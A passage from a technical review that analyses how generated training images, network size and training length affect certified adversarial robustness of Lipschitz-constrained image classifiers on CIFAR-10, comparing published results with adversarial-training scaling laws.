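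Altstidl and colleagues' experiments with pools of different sizes provide a more direct test. Certified accuracy improved as the pools grew to about a million images, and the generalization gap shrank along a similar curve. Ease alone would not produce this improvement, because the images in a pool of 50,000 should be about as easy as those in a pool of a million, and the generated share of each epoch was the same for every pool. The number of different images therefore matters, apart from how easy they are.

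This does not rule out an additional benefit from easier images. The improved 2021 loss for the l-infinity-distance net gives some indirect support for this because it ignores misclassified images late in training, but it also changed the early phase. BRONet's loss does roughly the opposite by giving hard images more weight.

A cleaner experiment would remove the hardest real images and train on the rest, without generated images and with the same number of training steps. Certified accuracy should rise if hard images waste capacity, and fall if the network mainly needs more variety, because fewer different images would remain. Another experiment could compare adding easy generated images with adding the same number of hard ones, after checking that both sets have correct labels. Hu and colleagues report neither experiment.

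### More correct predictions or larger radii

Certified accuracy can rise because a network classifies more images correctly or because it certifies more of the images it already gets right. Altstidl and colleagues sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by whether their best LOT and SortNet networks classified them correctly and certified them. The table shows totals from their counts. For SortNet, the accuracies calculated from these totals differ from the published ones by up to half a percentage point.

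| Network | Generated images | Correct | Correct and certified | Share of correct images certified | Wrong but certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 40 layers | no | 7,721 | 6,453 | 83.6% | 860 |
| LOT, 40 layers | yes | 8,142 | 6,905 | 84.8% | 667 |
| SortNet without dropout | no | 5,629 | 3,696 | 65.7% | 1,267 |
| SortNet without dropout | yes | 5,476 | 4,154 | 75.9% | 2,073 |

LOT gained 452 certified images and SortNet gained 458, but in different ways. LOT classified 421 more images correctly and certified nearly the same share of its correctly classified images as before. At the old share, the 421 additional images would account for about 350 of the 452 gained. SortNet classified 153 fewer images correctly but certified a much larger share of those it got right.

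SortNet's wrong predictions also became more stable. The number of misclassified images with a valid certificate rose from 1,267 to 2,073 for SortNet, while it fell from 860 to 667 for LOT. The distributions of certified radii match these counts. Generated images increased SortNet's radii for both correct and incorrect predictions. They changed LOT's radii little, increasing them slightly for correct predictions and decreasing them slightly for incorrect ones.

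Altstidl and colleagues conclude that LOT gained from better generalization on clean images and SortNet from larger radii. For LOT, this describes the totals but not what happened to individual images. The LOT trained with generated images made correct, certified predictions on 698 images where the LOT trained without them did not. The second network still classified 573 of those images correctly. On another 221 images, both networks were correct but only the second certified its prediction. Images that both networks classified correctly therefore account for 352 of the net gain of 452.

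The share of certified images barely changed because other images took their place. The LOT trained with generated images correctly classified 603 images that the other LOT had misclassified, but certified only 125 of them. Many images near the decision boundary thus moved to the correct side with a small margin, and many that already had a small margin gained a larger one, so clean accuracy and radii both improved.

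Both patterns are compatible with a smaller generalization gap. An overfitted network can have wider margins on its training images than on new ones, and more training images can reduce that difference even if clean accuracy doesn't rise. SortNet's pattern would also fit the account of Hu and colleagues, since the network made fewer correct predictions but had wider margins. But with real images alone, dropout lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raised certified accuracy by 2.3, so this tradeoff doesn't require easier images.

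For both networks, many test images had certified radii well beyond the one required. Altstidl and colleagues suggest requiring smaller radii for such images during training. If this frees capacity for images that fall just short of the required radius, it would raise certified accuracy without new data.

### Underfitting in the largest networks

Underfitting no longer seems a good description of the largest networks trained on CIFAR. *LipNeXt* attributes their drop in certified accuracy at larger sizes to robust overfitting, and CHORD LiResNet's large gain from generated images also suggests overfitting. The Lipschitz constraint may still keep these networks from reaching the desired margin on some training images, but they also have enough capacity to memorize a dataset this small.

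On ImageNet, with its much larger training set, underfitting may still be the bigger problem. That would fit with two results there. *LipNeXt*'s network improved steadily as it grew wider, and BRONet and CHORD LiResNet gained less from generated images. Those gains may also be smaller because there were too few generated images.

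## Is certified robustness limited by data in the way adversarial training is?

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has kept rising as researchers increased the number of generated images in adversarial training from one million to hundreds of millions. The Lipschitz-constrained networks that Altstidl and colleagues tested improved very little beyond one million images. The contrast is partly because the adversarial training runs with more images were also longer. Some difference probably remains beyond that, and it is clearest for networks with l-infinity certificates.

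### Adversarial training with hundreds of millions of images

Gowal and colleagues compared 1 million and 100 million DDPM images at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. With the larger set, accuracy under attack rose from 60.73% to 63.38% for a Wide ResNet-28-10 and from 63.58% to 66.10% for a Wide ResNet-70-16. But they also increased training from 400 to 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each. A run of 400 epochs processes only 20 million images, so it could not have used most of the larger set. The gain of about 2.5 points therefore comes from both more images and five times as much training.

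Better generators seem to have helped too. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with a Wide ResNet-70-16 and at most 50 million EDM images. That is 4.6 points more than the same architecture had reached with 100 million DDPM images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how network size, number of images and generator quality work together. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the test loss with the formula

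loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Both B and E depend on the generator's FID. The fitted value of E is 0.48 for a perfect generator and 0.56 for PFGM++, which has an FID of 1.76, and more images from PFGM++ would not remove that difference.

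According to the fit, the best use of ten times as much compute is to train a network about 3.0 times as large on about 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it processed. With the same compute, a network with less than a third of the parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best result, 73.71%, came from a larger network that processed 500 million images and used 300 million distinct generated images. Brau and colleagues still call this the state of the art in their 2026 tutorial.

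Nearly all the runs used for the fit processed each image only once, so D measures the length of training as well as the number of different images. The fit shows that adversarial training benefits from processing more images, but not how much of that benefit would remain if a network trained repeatedly on the same million images.

The fit also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Human-level accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the training compute of the record network. Accuracy levels off partly because an attack can alter an image so much that its label no longer fits. Three of the researchers tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images on which their network failed. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. Certified networks face the same difficulty, because a certificate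 at 8/255 has to cover such changes too.

### Does a larger pool help certified networks?

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that using more than a million generated images did not improve certified accuracy further for any network size. Their full results support this. Across the 27 configurations they trained on CIFAR-10, replacing a pool of 1 million images with one of 10 million changed certified accuracy by an average of 0.03 points. The largest rise was 0.36 points and the largest fall was 0.68, both within the variation they expect between single runs.

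One possible objection is that the networks did not train long enough to use the larger pool. Each epoch draws 35,000 generated images, so one can count how many each run used:

| Network | Epochs | Generated images drawn | Passes through 10 million | Certified, pool of 1 million | Certified, pool of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 40 layers | 200 | 7 million | 0.7 | 67.34% | 67.58% |
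| LOT, 40 layers | 600 | 21 million | 2.1 | 68.93% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet, 18 blocks | 800 | 28 million | 2.8 | 66.97% | 67.06% |
| GloroNet, 18 blocks | 2,400 | 84 million | 8.4 | 68.05% | 68.11% |
| l-infinity-distance net | 1,600 | 56 million | 5.6 | 37.53% | 37.03% |
| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 210 million | 21 | 41.76% | 41.78% |

The shortest LOT runs could not have used the whole pool of 10 million images. If the program drew images at random, these runs used about half of the pool, still five times as many different images as the smaller pool contains. If short training had hidden a benefit, the larger pool's advantage should have grown with longer training, but averaged over the three sizes of LOT, it was 0.19 points after 200 epochs, 0.16 after 400 and 0.17 after 600. The other networks went through the larger pool several times and gained nothing either.

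Repeating images did not seem to hurt SortNet. Its certified accuracy was the same with the pool of 1 million images, where it saw each image about 210 times, as with the larger pool, where it saw each image about 21 times.

LOT may benefit slightly from more than a million images. All nine of its configurations did better with 5 million images than with 1 million, by 0.2 points on average, but did not improve further with 10 million. Under LOT's original learning-rate schedule, going from 1 to 5 million added only 0.06 points.

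Certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated images at most up to about a million, although Brau and colleagues cite this study for the claim without that limit. Certified accuracy rose both from 1 to 5 million images and from 5 to 10 million in only 4 of the 27 configurations. If pool size had no effect and the three results fell in random order, we would expect 4 or 5.

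### A fairer comparison with adversarial training

Altstidl and colleagues contrast their result with the gain Gowal and colleagues found, but they changed only the size of the pool, not the length of training. Their tables allow a comparison closer to the one in adversarial training. Going from 200 epochs with 1 million images to 600 epochs with 10 million raised the 40-layer LOT from 67.34% to 69.03%, a gain of 1.69 points, of which longer training on the smaller pool accounts for 1.59. Tripling the training of the largest GloroNet and enlarging its pool in the same way added 1.14 points, of which 1.08 came from longer training.

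Some of the gain in adversarial training may therefore also come from longer training. But robust overfitting often sets in late in training, and Wang and colleagues found that it decreases as the number of generated images grows. The additional images may therefore make longer training worthwhile.

For certified networks, Altstidl and colleagues found a difference of less than half a point between the best epoch and the last, with no clear relation to the number of generated images. They conclude that robust overfitting is not a problem for these methods. But their test only detects a decline within a single run, so it doesn't rule out a large gap between training and test accuracy, such as the 13 points they measured for SortNet on real images without dropout.

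The l-infinity networks match the adversarial training experiments most closely because they use the same norm and radius. They gained little even with both longer training and a larger pool of images. SortNet without dropout went from 41.51% to 41.78% with twice the training and ten times the images, and the l-infinity-distance net went from 36.98% to 37.03%.

Altstidl and colleagues cite the convergence theorem for Lipschitz-constrained networks to explain why certified networks need fewer images. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it can't explain why the gains level off at a million images rather than at ten thousand or a billion.

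### Five points per doubling on real images

Prach and Lampert, by contrast, found that more data substantially improved certified accuracy. They trained two 1-Lipschitz networks, one convolutional and one with eight fully connected layers, on subsets of the real CIFAR-10 training images. They kept compute equal by training for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255. Longer training on a fixed set helped much less, with diminishing returns.

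The rate of 5 points applies to the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy stayed almost flat near chance while the training set was small. On MNIST, it flattened as it neared 100%.

Prach and Lampert suggest why each doubling might help by a similar amount. Suppose the result on a test image depends on a fixed number of its closest training images. The chance that the nth training image is one of them is proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n over a doubling is about 0.69, whether the training set grows from 1,000 to 2,000 images or from 25,000 to 50,000. Distances between CIFAR-10 images also suggest that they vary in only about 28 dimensions. If so, doubling the training set brings the closest training image only about 2.4% nearer, and bringing it to a typical distance close to 1 would require at least 10^31 images.

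They also prove that robust learning can need far more data in the l2 norm, which the two-Gaussian theorem does not cover. In their example, each input has d values. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of them. The last value is tiny, and its sign equals the label. A classifier that uses only the last value is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can set that value to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, and it can only guess the labels of combinations missing from the training set. There are 2^(d−1) combinations, so the number of examples a robust classifier needs grows exponentially with d.

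CIFAR-10 partly resembles this example, although its photographs don't follow an arbitrary rule. Prach and Lampert kept only the 16 strongest and the 2,560 weakest principal components of each image. An ordinary network still classified 86% of the test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 35%, compared with 62% on complete images.

### Why generated images don't follow the same rule

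Brau and colleagues quote 5 points per doubling when discussing generated images, but the rule comes from real images and training sets of at most 50,000. Adding a million images to CIFAR-10 makes the training set 21 times larger, or 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points at that rate. The 40-layer LOT's certified accuracy would rise from 64.39% to about 86%, well above the 81% clean accuracy it actually reached, and would pass 100% with 10 million images.

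The measured gains are much smaller:

| Method | Added images | Doublings | Gain in points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 1 million generated | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| GloroNet, 18 blocks | 1 million generated | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

CHORD LiResNet gained 8.9 points on CIFAR-10, the largest gain so far. Prach and Lampert report that it used a million generated images, which would mean a gain of 2.0 points per doubling of the training set. The tutorial's other figure, a gain of up to 8 points from generated data, is roughly consistent.

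The flattening of the S-shaped curve explains only a little of the shortfall. A logistic curve that runs from 10% to 100% and rises 5 points per doubling at 62% would still gain about 19 points over the next 4.4 doublings. The curve would have to level off well below 100% to explain the rest.

A more likely reason is that generated images add less information than new photographs. Everything the generator learned about CIFAR-10 came from the same 50,000 images, whereas each doubling in the subset experiment added photographs that were new to the network. The smoothing result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because real photographs added only 1.5 points per doubling there. But a classifier had selected and labeled those photographs, and many didn't match their labels.

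Prach and Lampert also tried generated images, using up to a million of the EDM images from Wang and colleagues. Certified accuracy kept rising beyond 50,000 images, but the gains eventually diminished even though the 1-Lipschitz network stayed the same. Differences between the networks in separate papers therefore can't be the only cause of the shortfall. A lack of training can't be the only cause either, because they used 3,000 epochs for every training set. The run with a million images processed 3 billion in total, six times as many as the record run in adversarial training.

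They suggest that the networks were too small for so many images and that the generated images may be of lower quality. Their randomized smoothing result favors the first explanation. The smoothed classifier's estimated robust accuracy scaled very well with additional data, and the network inside it has no Lipschitz constraint. If that network can keep learning from generated images, poor image quality can't fully explain why the constrained networks stop improving. This evidence is preliminary because they estimated the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 1,000 noisy copies per image, without the confidence bounds that a certificate requires.

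To measure directly how many new photographs a large pool of generated images can replace, one could train a diffusion model on 25,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. One could then compare a classifier trained on those 25,000 photographs and the diffusion model's images with a classifier trained on all 50,000 photographs.

### What limits certified accuracy now?

The number of generated images no longer appears to limit the networks that Altstidl and colleagues tested. More real photographs would probably still help, but they are hard to get. CIFAR-10 came from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators have withdrawn because it contained offensive images.

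Once generated images have closed the gap between training and test accuracy, a network's test accuracy can rise further only if its training accuracy rises too. That makes capacity a likely limit on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit their training images with wide margins, but this finding applies to 50,000 images, and they expect larger sets to require larger networks. Going from 10 to 40 layers added only about a point to LOT, but LipNeXt, trained with generated images, gained 2.5 points at 36/255 when it doubled in size. The arrangement of the layers matters too, since CHORD LiResNet's dense layers roughly doubled its gain from generated images.

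These larger networks may also need more than a million images, since the saturation result comes from smaller networks and may not carry over. Training CHORD LiResNet or LipNeXt on pools of 1, 5 and 10 million images, with the same number of training steps, would test this.

Compute is a weaker limit, and how much it matters depends on the network. LOT's longest run processed 30 million images. The record network in adversarial training processed 500 million, and the attack makes each adversarial training step take about nine times as much compute. LOT and GloroNet were still improving when training ended, gaining about 0.4 points from the last 50% increase in epochs. SortNet processed 300 million images in its longest runs and gained almost nothing from the second half.

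The looseness of the certificate lowers certified accuracy only slightly at small l2 radii. For CHORD LiResNet, a perfect certificate could add at most 4.2 points at a radius of 36/255. At 108/255 it could add up to 16 points, and better certificates might help more there than additional training images would.

At l-infinity 8/255, the best SortNet has a certified accuracy of 41.78%, 32 points below the record of 73.71% for accuracy under attack. SortNet classifies only 54.75% of unperturbed images correctly, so certifying every one of those images would close only 13 points of the gap. The other 19 points come from images that SortNet misclassifies without an attack, and training on generated images did not change its accuracy on unperturbed images.
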